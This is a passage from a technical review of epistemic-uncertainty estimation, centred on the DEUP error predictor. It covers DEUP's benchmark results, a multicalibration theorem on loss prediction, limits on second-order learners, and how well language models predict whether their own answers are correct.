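Researchers who study curiosity looked for reducible error long before these methods existed. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions, which avoids the noisy TV problem. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed a related idea for robots in 2007. Their robot divides its experiences into regions, tracks how quickly its prediction errors fall in each one, and favors the regions where they fall fastest.

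Learning progress is the drop in a model's error over a period of training. If the average squared error on television static is 9 both before and after, the progress is zero. If the error on a new toy falls from 9 to 4, the progress is 5. As with the holdout model, noise adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Learning progress also gives no weight to errors that the learner can't correct. This is an advantage over DEUP when the learner can only fit straight lines to x², because DEUP's score would keep leading it to sample the same places.

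However, progress is measured from past errors, so a robot can't measure it in a region it has never entered. Even in a region it has explored, its errors may not fall before a breakthrough. DEUP can score an unvisited input from its density and variance, provided that the relation between these features and error still holds there.

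## Do its scores track real errors on unfamiliar inputs?

Lahlou and colleagues tested whether the relation between density, variance and error carries over to unfamiliar inputs. They used a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and showed it pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Neither DEUP nor the methods it was compared with trained on any house numbers. DEUP's error predictor learned about large errors from the temporary networks described earlier, each of which had trained without two of the ten classes.

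The correct output for a house number is again zero for every class, so if the network gives the classes probabilities p₁ to p₁₀, its loss is

−ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − p₁₀)

The loss is about 0.51 nats when the network assigns every class a probability of 0.05, and about 4.6 nats when it assigns 0.99 to "truck" and almost nothing to the other classes. The loss therefore measures misplaced confidence. The network's own entropy would rank these two pictures in the wrong order, because the second output looks far more certain.

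The table shows averages over three training runs. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the losses across the house numbers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. The table also introduces two comparison methods. DUQ scores a picture by how far its features are from those typical of each class, and DUE applies a Gaussian process to the features a network has learned.

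| Method | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not reported | 0.929 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP's lead over the ensemble in rank correlation is larger than the variation between runs but small in practice. If the scores and losses are related like two correlated Gaussian variables, DEUP gives the higher score to the picture with the larger loss in about 65% of random pairs, compared with about 63% for the ensemble. The network's outputs exactly determine the loss on a house number, so a perfect score would reach a correlation of 1. DEUP and the ensemble separated the two collections equally well.

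Some of the lead may come from the missing classes, which gave the second model examples of failure to learn from that the rival methods didn't have. All the methods used the same photographs, so this is a legitimate advantage of the training scheme. But a rival score tuned on the same missing classes might have narrowed the gap.

Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract a noise estimate, so the experiment tests the prediction of total error. This makes no difference for the house numbers alone, because every picture has the same correct output and the noise is zero. It could affect the AUROC, which also depends on the scores of ordinary photographs, some of which have ambiguous labels.

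### Which inputs the error predictor needed

Lahlou and colleagues also trained the error predictor on different combinations of inputs and measured the rank correlation on the house numbers again.

| Inputs to the error predictor | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Density, variance and the bit for training examples | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density and the bit | 0.403 | 0.421 |
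| Variance and the bit | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Image alone | 0.352 | 0.376 |

DEUP does worse than the ensemble when its only input is the image, and adding the image to density and variance lowers the correlation. This makes sense, because an error predictor that works from pixels has to extrapolate to house numbers, which it has never seen, while density and variance have the same meaning for a house number as for a truck.

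The paper is inconsistent about two of these figures. The main results list 0.426 for density and variance, but the comparison of inputs lists it for those two plus the bit. The text also gives about 0.366 for the image alone, instead of 0.352. Neither discrepancy changes which figures are above or below the ensemble's 0.381.

The variance feature, which comes from DUE, has a rank correlation of 0.378 when used directly as the score, and density has one of 0.305. The error predictor's correlation is 0.04 to 0.05 higher than the variance's. This is the clearest published evidence that learning from errors improves on using the features alone, because the one-dimensional optimization experiment did not compare the error predictor with the raw variance.

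The reported correlation of 0.403 is odd for an error predictor that receives only density and the bit. No house-number picture is in the training set, so the bit is zero for all of them and the predictor can rank them only by density. If its predicted loss fell steadily as density rose, the correlation would stay at 0.305. Either the learned relation changes direction at some density, or the two figures come from different fitted models. The first would be a concern, because the density where it changes may be wrong for another kind of unfamiliar picture.

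### Corrupted photographs

Lahlou and colleagues also tested DEUP on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur and impulse noise. For every kind of corruption, DEUP's scores had a higher rank correlation with the error than the other methods' scores did. The corrupted photographs keep their original labels, so the test covers ordinary classification mistakes.

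It is also a less direct test of excess risk, because heavy blur can remove the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which raises the loss of even the best possible predictor. Without a noise estimate, a high DEUP score on a blurred photograph may reflect information lost to the blur, a weakness of the network, or both.

### Predicting errors on drug pairs

In the drug experiment, the model predicts a numerical score for the synergy of two cancer drugs. Lahlou and colleagues used 1,385 drug pairs that other researchers had tested on one line of cancer cells, training on 40% of the pairs and testing on 30%. The test pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they are new examples rather than a new kind of input.

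| Method | Correlation of score with error | Log-likelihood per pair | Outcomes inside the 68% interval | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | −20.1 | 11.4% | 3.1 |
| DUE | 0.12 | −13.0 | 15.2% | 3.5 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.30 | −14.3 | 10.8% | 3.4 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | −3.5 | 36.1% | 13.1 |

The 68% interval extends one predicted standard deviation on either side of the prediction, so about 68% of outcomes should fall inside it. For DEUP, 36.1% do, which is much better than the other methods' results, but its intervals are still far too narrow. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, DEUP's intervals would have to be about 2.1 times as wide to hold 68% of outcomes, and the ensemble's about 7.4 times as wide.

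Part of this difference arises because only DEUP's intervals include noise, which an interval must allow for if it is meant to contain outcomes. DEUP's error predictor learns the total error, including noise. The ensemble and dropout networks were trained to minimise squared error and output only a prediction, so their intervals reflect disagreement between predictions.

The same difference in scale affects the log-likelihood, the average log of the probability density a method assigns to the actual outcome. An error of two predicted standard deviations lowers it by 2 nats, and an error of five lowers it by 12.5. If every standard deviation from the ensemble were 1.7, half its average interval width, its log-likelihood of −14.3 would correspond to a typical error of about 8.6. A method that gave every pair a standard deviation of 8.6, regardless of the inputs, would score about −3.6, almost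 the same as DEUP. This rough calculation suggests that a single constant could account for most of DEUP's advantage in log-likelihood.

The correlation with error doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it is better evidence that DEUP's scores are higher for drug pairs the network predicts badly. Even perfect standard deviations could not reach a correlation of 1, because individual errors vary randomly. With Gaussian errors the limit is about 0.80, and it is lower if the standard deviations are similar to one another. Lahlou and colleagues estimate the limit for each method by simulating errors from its standard deviations. DEUP reaches 75% of its limit and the ensemble reaches 50%.

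DUE's percentage of its limit is too uncertain to rank it against DEUP. It is 80%, higher than DEUP's, but has a reported uncertainty of 79 percentage points. The limit itself is only 0.15 because DUE gives almost the same standard deviation to every pair. Lahlou and colleagues subtracted no noise in this experiment either, so DEUP's correlation of 0.47 describes total error.

### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a weak test

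The AUROC on house numbers measures out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Researchers often use it to evaluate epistemic uncertainty because it needs only two collections of inputs, whereas measuring excess risk requires the true distribution of outcomes. Paplhám and colleagues show that the two tasks call for different scores. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on testing hypotheses, the best detector ranks inputs by the ratio

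p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

where each p is the density of x in one of the two collections. The ratio doesn't involve the outcomes, the loss or the predictor. If the image network learned to output zero for every house number, its excess risk on them would vanish, but the ideal detector would flag them as strongly as before. The opposite mismatch occurs when a learner fits straight lines to x². The best line has an excess risk of 0.11 at x = 0, in the middle of the training data, where a detector has no reason to flag anything.

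| Test | Score that would do best | Published result for DEUP |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with loss | Roughly, the pointwise risk | 0.426 on house numbers |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Ratio of input densities | AUROC of 0.933 on house numbers |
| Withholding predictions to reduce total loss | Pointwise risk | None |
| Withholding predictions to reduce excess risk | Excess risk | None |
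| Active learning | Expected fall in error after retraining | None on a standard pool of images |

Paplhám and colleagues (July 2026) compare these tasks on images with repeated human labels, which they use to approximate the true distribution. They use CIFAR-10H, eight collections from the DCIC suite covering subjects such as plankton and tree species, and a set of faces whose ages many people guessed. To test a score against excess risk, they withhold the inputs with the highest scores and average the excess risk of the rest. They repeat this for every possible number of withheld inputs, average the results, and rescale so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

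The fourteen methods tested included ensembles and dropout but no loss predictor. On CIFAR-10H under log loss, a five-network ensemble scored 0.478. The best result, 0.153, came from an evidential network, a single network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities.

The rankings of the methods depended heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by excess risk had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of similar images (from the related collection CIFAR-100), and 0.04 with the ranking by detection of very different images. SVHN, a set of house numbers, is one of the four sets of very different images, so a method's AUROC on it is almost useless for judging how well the method estimates excess risk on ordinary photographs. The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance, because the excess-risk rankings from different training runs had a correlation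 of 0.93. The rankings agreed better on the faces, where the corresponding correlations were 0.64 and 0.47.

Paplhám and colleagues also used the true excess risk to choose which examples to label in active learning. This did about as well as random choice or worse on the DCIC collections, but better than random choice on the faces. On both kinds of data, standard scores such as the entropy of the forecast were generally better for choosing examples. A perfect DEUP score would have the same limitation, so a poor result in active learning would not show that the score is wrong.

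### Total risk and excess risk

Someone who withholds predictions to reduce total loss should rank inputs by their risk, including noise. Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two photographs. In the first, people split evenly between cat and dog, and the classifier predicts the same split, so the risk is 0.69 nats and the excess risk is zero. In the second, everyone sees a cat but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the risk is 0.60 nats, all of it excess. A user who wants to reduce total loss should therefore withhold the first prediction before the second, but only withholding the second reduces excess risk.

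Such reversals are rare on CIFAR-10H for networks trained on one label per image. Ranking the test photographs by risk gives almost the same order as ranking them by excess risk, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and 69% of the risk is excess. This suggests that leaving out the noise estimate in DEUP's image experiments has little effect on how ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs rank.

The agreement between risk and excess risk weakens as the main predictor improves. On the DCIC collections, Paplhám and colleagues trained networks first on one label per image and then on the full distribution of human labels. Excess risk typically fell from 59% to 37% of total risk, and the correlation between risk and excess risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection of tree photographs, the two tasks' rankings of the methods were only weakly correlated (0.25). A loss prediction that still includes irreducible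 error is therefore a poorer substitute for excess risk when the main predictor is already good.

Some users want to limit both quantities. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is then a weighted sum of noise and excess risk, (1 − λ)A(x) + λER(x), with λ between ½ and 1. If we replace the true quantities with DEUP's estimates and divide by λ, the score becomes

e(x) − ((2λ − 1)/λ) a(x)

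The weight λ sets how much of the noise estimate to subtract. The user subtracts none of it at λ = ½, two thirds at λ = 0.75, and all of it at λ = 1.

### A loss predictor on a larger data set

An independent benchmark includes loss prediction, but in a different form from DEUP. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, compares nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. It cites DEUP as a source for its loss predictor, which is a small extra output on the main network. The network and this output train together on the same examples, with a penalty on the squared difference between predicted and actual loss. The predictor therefore learns from in-sample losses, as Yoo and Kweon's module does, and it receives neither a density nor a variance as input.

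On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues first measured how well each score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. Most methods came within 0.014 of the AUROC of an ordinary network that uses its own probabilities. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but they classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared in a comparison at similar accuracy. The loss predictor did not stand out.

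On ImageNet, the AUROC for spotting mistakes stayed almost constant as image corruption grew more severe, even though accuracy fell below 25%. This was true of the loss predictor and every other method except the Mahalanobis detector. But on CIFAR-10, the methods got worse at spotting mistakes as accuracy fell. The ImageNet result shows that a loss predictor can keep ranking its network's errors on degraded images even without out-of-sample training. But it gives no reason to prefer a loss predictor to the ordinary network's own probabilities, because their AUROC also stayed almost constant.

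A score fitted to one kind of unfamiliar input may work less well on others, as happened with the Mahalanobis detector. It measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class, and it learns how to weight these distances from a mix of ordinary and corrupted images. It was the best method at detecting corruption of the severity it had trained on, but it lost this advantage when the corruption was one level more severe. DEUP's error predictor also trains on unfamiliar inputs, simulated by leaving out classes. Its lead on house numbers and corrupted photographs is evidence that it learned something more general, since neither closely resembles a missing class.

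Mucsányi and colleagues also examined methods that use the entropy formula to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods, which they interpret as a failure to separate the two. Paplhám and colleagues object that true noise and true excess risk can be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between them is 0.87, because the networks make most of their errors on ambiguous pictures. A high correlation between DEUP's noise estimate and its final score would therefore not prove that the subtraction had failed.

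Another reason for caution about DEUP's image results is that they all come from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less for nine of the thirteen tasks in the benchmark.

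## Can a second model know more about errors than the first?

If a second model can predict where the main predictor goes wrong, it seems we could use those predictions to improve the main predictor, after which no predictable errors should remain. Gollakota and colleagues formalize this puzzle in a theorem about binary classification, where the outcome y is 0 or 1 and the classifier outputs a probability p that y is 1.

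The theorem needs a baseline for judging loss predictions. Gollakota and colleagues use the self-entropy estimate, which is p(1 − p) for squared loss and the generalised entropy H(p) for other proper losses. It comes free with the classifier, so a trained loss predictor should at least beat it. The advantage of a loss predictor LP is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of the loss estimate:

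adv = E[(loss − H(p))²] − E[(loss − LP)²]

### Calibration and multicalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the inputs it assigns a probability of 0.7, 70% should have the outcome 1. Multicalibration requires this to hold within subgroups too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness standard, because a classifier can be right on average and still be systematically wrong about some groups of people.

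To define it, Gollakota and colleagues use a class C of tests. Each test c gives every input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest weighted average error that any test finds:

MCE = max over c in C of |E[(y − p) c]|

If the tests depend only on the predicted probability p, they measure ordinary calibration. Tests that also use the input's features can find errors in subgroups. The result depends on the class of tests, so a classifier may pass every test based on age alone and fail one that combines age with income.

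### Recovering the truth from the loss

Suppose a classifier predicts 0.7 for two equally large groups whose true rates are 0.9 and 0.5. The average rate is 0.7, so the classifier is calibrated. But a test that weights the first group's errors by 1 and the second's by −1 gives an average weighted error of 0.2.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Self-entropy estimate | 0.21 | 0.21 |
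| True expected loss | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Excess risk | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A loss predictor that can distinguish the groups will learn the losses 0.13 and 0.29, and these reveal the true rates. The squared loss is 0.09 when the outcome is 1 and 0.49 when it is 0, so an expected loss of 0.13 is only possible if the outcome is 1 in 90% of cases. If L is the expected loss and H′ is the slope of the entropy (1 − 2p for squared loss), the true rate is

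q = p + (L − H(p)) / H′(p)

The slope at 0.7 is −0.4, which gives a rate of 0.7 + 0.08/0.4 = 0.9 for the first group and 0.7 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.5 for the second. Replacing the old predictions with these rates lowers the average loss from 0.21 to 0.17. The self-entropy estimates become 0.09 and 0.25, which match the true losses, so the loss predictor can no longer improve on them.

This repair corrects the probabilities, but the classifier's accuracy stays at 70%. The new prediction for the second group gives class 1 a probability of 50%, so if the classifier has to name a class, it can still do no better than to name class 1 for both groups. A second model can therefore learn that the first is unreliable on certain inputs without learning the correct outputs.

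Both groups have the same excess risk, but the predicted loss is more than twice as high in the second group, so predicted loss alone would also misrank them.

### The theorem and its proof

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor can beat the self-entropy estimate if and only if the classifier has a matching multicalibration failure. Let F be a class of loss predictors. Each predictor f in F defines a test, (f − H(p)) H′(p), and C is the class of these tests. Then

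½ max adv over F ≤ MCE ≤ √(max adv over F′)

where F′ also contains blends of the self-entropy estimate with predictors from F. The left inequality means that a loss predictor with an advantage reveals a multicalibration failure at least half as large. By the right inequality, a failure of size m guarantees that some blend has an advantage of at least m². In the example, the perfect loss predictor has an advantage of 0.08² = 0.0064, and its test finds a failure of 0.0064. The theorem's bounds on that failure are 0.0032 and 0.08.

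The proof starts from an identity that holds for every proper loss on binary outcomes:

loss − H(p) = (y − p) H′(p)

For a given p, the loss is therefore a linear function of the outcome, and predicting one amounts to predicting the other. Let δ be the difference between the loss predictor and the self-entropy estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

adv = 2 E[δ H′(p) (y − p)] − E[δ²]

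The last term only reduces the advantage, so the expectation in the first term is at least half the advantage. That expectation is the failure that the test δH′(p) detects, which proves the left inequality.

If the test finds a failure of size m, the right inequality follows from adding mδ, rather than all of δ, to the self-entropy estimate. The advantage is then 2m² − m²E[δ²], which is at least m² because δ lies between −1 and 1. The proof assumes losses between 0 and 1. Log loss can be infinite, so it needs constraints that keep the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

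Gollakota and colleagues apply the theorem to networks with an extra output that predicts the loss, such as Yoo and Kweon's. When training ends, either the extra output is hardly better than the self-entropy estimate or the main output still has correctable errors. The extra output may still be useful during training because it can reveal regions where the main output is miscalibrated.

They also show that one sufficiently multicalibrated classifier can provide good loss estimates for a family of losses. A practitioner who cares about several losses could therefore improve the classifier instead of training an error predictor for each.

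### Weak signals near 0.5

The slope H′(p) and the signal in the loss both shrink as p approaches 0.5, and the signal disappears at 0.5, the blind spot. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.55 for two equal groups whose true rates are 0.75 and 0.35. The excess risk is again 0.04 in both groups, but the expected losses are 0.2275 and 0.2675, much closer together than in the earlier example. The largest possible advantage is 0.0004, one sixteenth of its earlier value.

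Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. For instance, adding 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the outcome is 1 moves the blind spot from 0.5 to 0.7. The added amount doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best prediction stays the same.

### Experiments on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues test the connection on two public data sets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They train six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors receive both the input features and the classifier's prediction. They measure multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any of 13 or 15 subgroups, defined by features such as occupation and education.

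The loss predictors had a larger advantage over classifiers with a larger multicalibration error. For the three poorly calibrated kinds of classifier (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

These results support the theorem's practical conclusion, although the measured error covers a fixed list of subgroups rather than the tests in the theorem. They also suggest a limitation of DEUP, because a well-trained classifier on ordinary tabular data may leave a loss predictor almost nothing to learn.

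Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use loss prediction to check how well a classifier's confidence ranks its mistakes. A selective classifier depends on this ranking because it withholds predictions when its confidence is low. They argue that if no second model can predict the mistakes better than the classifier's confidence does, the ranking must be close to ideal.

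This is a looser claim than the theorem, because an advantage in squared error does not require a better ranking. If a classifier is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, a loss predictor can correct the size of every estimate without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar effect on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one constant, improved calibration but hardly improved the choice of which predictions to withhold. Ensembles improved that choice the most.

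### When the second model has an edge

The theorem shows that a correction exists, but the main predictor's developers may not have made it or been able to. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere and can't retrain it. The hospital has patients' medical histories and doctors' observations, which the model never received. A simple loss predictor that uses this information may find errors that the developers could not have found from the X-rays alone.

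A more powerful second model can also find patterns that the first was too simple to learn. It may then be better to replace the first model, unless running the stronger one on every input would take too much compute. In that case, loss predictions can help decide which inputs to send to the stronger model.

DEUP's error predictor often has an advantage of this kind, because the main predictor doesn't use the density or variance features directly. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.9 in a sparse region where the true rate is 0.7. An error predictor that receives the density can learn that the expected loss there is 0.25, although the self-entropy estimate is 0.09. But a classifier that received the same density could use it to lower the prediction to 0.7. This also applies to DEUP's test on house numbers, where the correct output is zero for every class. If low density predicts a high loss there,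 it also shows that the network's probabilities are too high.

The theorem holds for one data distribution at a time, so a classifier can be multicalibrated on its original data and fail on new data. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective classifiers fell further short of ideal ranking as CIFAR-10 photographs became more corrupted. The classifiers also performed worse on a cancer-detection task when the images came from a different hospital system. A loss predictor trained on labelled examples of the new data could detect such failures, but one could also use those labels to correct the classifier. Without the labels, the loss predictor has to rely on features whose relation to error stays the same in the new data.

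### Knowing the size of an error but not its sign

Regression suits DEUP better than binary classification does, because a second model can learn how far off a prediction is likely to be without learning in which direction. Under squared loss, the risk is the noise variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, and squaring removes the sign. This is an inference from the risk formula, not part of the theorem.

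Suppose the main predictor outputs 5 everywhere and the noise variance is 4. Near the training data the true mean is 5. Far from the data it is 3 at half the inputs and 7 at the other half, and the features don't distinguish the two kinds. The expected loss is 4 near the data and 8 far from it, so an error predictor that receives the density can learn that the excess risk is 0 in the first region and 4 in the second. But this knowledge can't improve the prediction, because adding any constant c to the predictions far from the data would raise the average loss there by c².

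If the main predictor also outputs a variance, a developer can use the error predictor to raise it from 4 to 8. The variance would then match the predictor's total error, but it would not show how much of that error is noise.

In binary classification, the loss does not reveal the same situation, as with the bag of biased coins. If the error predictor can't distinguish the groups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the expected loss of predicting 0.7 equals the self-entropy estimate, so DEUP needs repeated labels to detect the excess risk.

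For some tasks, the first model gives no self-entropy estimate to compare with the second model's prediction. An image segmentation model, for example, outlines the objects in a picture, and its output doesn't necessarily imply an expected error. Gollakota and colleagues mention the Segment Anything Model (2023), which has a module that predicts how well each outline overlaps with the true one.

### Can training reward an honest report of ignorance?

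Other theoretical results challenge a different way of learning epistemic uncertainty, in which a second-order learner outputs a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability. For a coin, this is a curve over the possible biases, which should be wide after few tosses and narrow after many. The learner adjusts the curve to minimise a loss that compares it with one observed outcome at a time. Critics call this approach "direct" epistemic uncertainty prediction, but they don't mean DEUP, which Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe separately as a kind of meta-learner.

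Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements for the loss. The learner's uncertainty should fall on average as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the curve should narrow to a point at the true probability. They first examine a loss that averages an ordinary loss over the curve. For squared loss, if θ is a probability drawn from the curve, this average is

E[(θ − y)²] = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

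The learner can always reduce this loss by removing the variance, no matter how little data it has. After two heads in three tosses, the curve with the lowest loss is a single point at 2/3, which represents complete certainty.

Many researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a uniform curve. Bengs and colleagues prove that if the penalty's weight is too small, the learner still outputs complete certainty. If the weight is too large, the curve stays wide even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that their proofs may leave out a range of weights.

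In their simulations, the width of the curve after a given number of tosses depended heavily on the weight, which the researchers had chosen. After 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy of the curve was 4.9 bits with a weight of 0.1 and 8.2 bits with a weight of 10, compared with 10.0 bits for a uniform curve. The second curve is therefore about ten times as wide as the first. The curves did narrow as the number of tosses grew, so the learner was responding to evidence.

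Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the argument to losses in general, for classification and regression. They conclude that there "seems to be no" loss on single outcomes that a learner minimizes in expectation only by reporting its actual beliefs. They hedge because their theorems cover two broad families of losses, but not every possible loss.

The earlier coin example shows why the problem is so general. One learner is certain that the coin is fair, and the other considers every bias equally likely. Both make the same forecast for the next toss, so they expect the same loss from any given report. No loss on single tosses can therefore make one report uniquely best for the first learner and a different report uniquely best for the second.

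The conclusion depends on requiring an honest report to be the only best choice. The squared error of the curve's average is lowest for an honest report, but equally low for every other curve with the same average. As worded, the 2023 theorem for classification would rule out even this loss, so the conclusion is safer when stated with the strict requirement.

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the data. Single outcomes provide evidence about a probability, but a second-order learner would need a sample of probabilities, and each input has only one true probability. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

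Using pairs of outcomes partly overcomes the obstacle, as it did for noise estimation. The learner who is certain that the coin is fair assigns probability 1/4 to two heads, while the other learner assigns 1/3, so a loss on pairs can distinguish them.

### Does the result apply to DEUP?

Lahlou and colleagues reply to the 2022 paper in one sentence, saying that conditioning the error predictor on the dataset addresses the concern about second-order predictors trained on the input alone. Bengs and colleagues point out that a wide curve is appropriate after ten tosses but not after ten thousand, and that the loss doesn't take the learner's current knowledge into account. The reply answers part of this criticism, because DEUP's dataset-dependent features allow the score at the same input to fall as the training set grows.

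But conditioning on the data set changes only the predictor's input, and the theorems are about what the loss rewards. If a second-order learner received the whole data set but still trained on single outcomes, the loss would reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty no more than before.

A better defence is that the theorems don't apply to the error predictor because it isn't a second-order learner. It outputs a single number, the expected loss, and training with squared loss moves that number toward the correct value. This defence is also an inference from the definitions, not a claim in either paper.

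A similar obstacle does affect the noise estimate. DEUP can learn the total loss from single outcomes, but it generally can't learn the excess risk without repeated outcomes or outside knowledge.

### Who checks the error predictor?

Even with the right incentive, an error predictor can be wrong. It is also a learned model, with a limited hypothesis space and finite data, so it has its own excess risk. A third model could learn to predict the second model's errors, but it would have the same weakness, as would any model added after it.

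Lahlou and colleagues expect that a learning algorithm that generalises well could in principle estimate errors at the "frontier of knowledge", their term for inputs unlike any seen so far. Developers could also hope that the main predictor generalises to such inputs, and DEUP exists because the predictor sometimes doesn't.

The error predictor may have an easier task than the first model because it can work with a few inputs, such as density and variance, instead of a whole image, and only has to learn how large errors tend to be. Its results on house numbers suggest that the relation between these inputs and error size can also hold for one unfamiliar kind of image.

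An error predictor can fail where the main predictor's errors are largest. Suppose the true mean is x² and the main predictor outputs 0 everywhere. Ignoring noise, its squared error is x⁴. The error predictor is a Gaussian process trained on errors at inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the average squared error is 0.2. Far from its training data, an ordinary Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, which a practitioner might well set to this average. At x = 3, the predicted error would then be close to 0.2, while the true squared error is 81.

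Using another Gaussian process's variance as the input doesn't necessarily help. With a standard covariance function, that variance levels off far from the data, so the error predictor receives nearly the same input at x = 3 and x = 30, even though the true squared errors are 81 and 810,000.

If the error predictor is a Gaussian process, users could also use its variance to judge when not to rely on its estimate. But this safeguard relies on the spread of a posterior, the measure that DEUP was meant to improve on. Practitioners can instead test the error predictor on a kind of unfamiliar input that they left out of its training. This gives direct evidence about that kind of input, but applying the result to other kinds requires an assumption about how errors generalise.

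## Does it work for large language models?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and its loss on the token that follows is the log loss. Any text the model has not trained on therefore supplies an out-of-sample loss for every token, which is one half of what DEUP needs. DEUP also has less competition from Bayesian methods here. In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, including Lahlou, (2026) argue that language models with a full posterior over their parameters remain infeasible in realistic systems.

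Noise is much harder to estimate. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) compares two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. Suppose ten continuations of the short prompt are equally likely and the model's forecast is exactly right. Its expected loss is ln 10, about 2.3 nats, and its excess risk is zero. If the model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.5 after the longer prompt, its loss is only 0.69 nats, but all of it is excess. Ranking the prompts by predicted loss alone would put their excess risks in the wrong order.

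One could estimate the noise from repeated outcomes, but most long passages occur only once, with one continuation. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a hypothesis that training on single reference texts leaves models miscalibrated to the variety of human language.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. If a model always names Sweden but splits its probability equally among four wordings, the entropy is 1.39 nats over wordings and zero over meanings. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that token probabilities can also be sharp when the answer is uncertain. The talk *Uncertainty in the LLM era* (Varoquaux, 2025) shows a generated biography of Einstein with the wrong month of birth. An average over tokens would hide this mistake, and marking the whole biography wrong would not locate it.

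*The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) finds that existing uncertainty estimators for language models do little better than chance on ambiguous questions, which have several valid answers. Its two test sets include estimates of the true distribution of answers, which would be needed to measure excess risk directly.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Marking each answer right or wrong gives a loss of 0 or 1 that doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used this loss to train language models at Anthropic to predict their own success. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict that share from the question alone.

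The method predicts correctness, defined as one minus the expected error, so its target includes any noise. But a trivia question with one right answer has no noise, because a fully informed predictor would always get it right. Total error then equals excess risk, so DEUP would have nothing to subtract.

The table gives results for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. The AUROC measures how well the score separates questions the model usually answers correctly from the rest. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

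| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

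The first four rows are the four training tasks, so the school maths problems were new in both cases. Broader training helped on those problems, but it also changed the predictions from mostly too low to too high.

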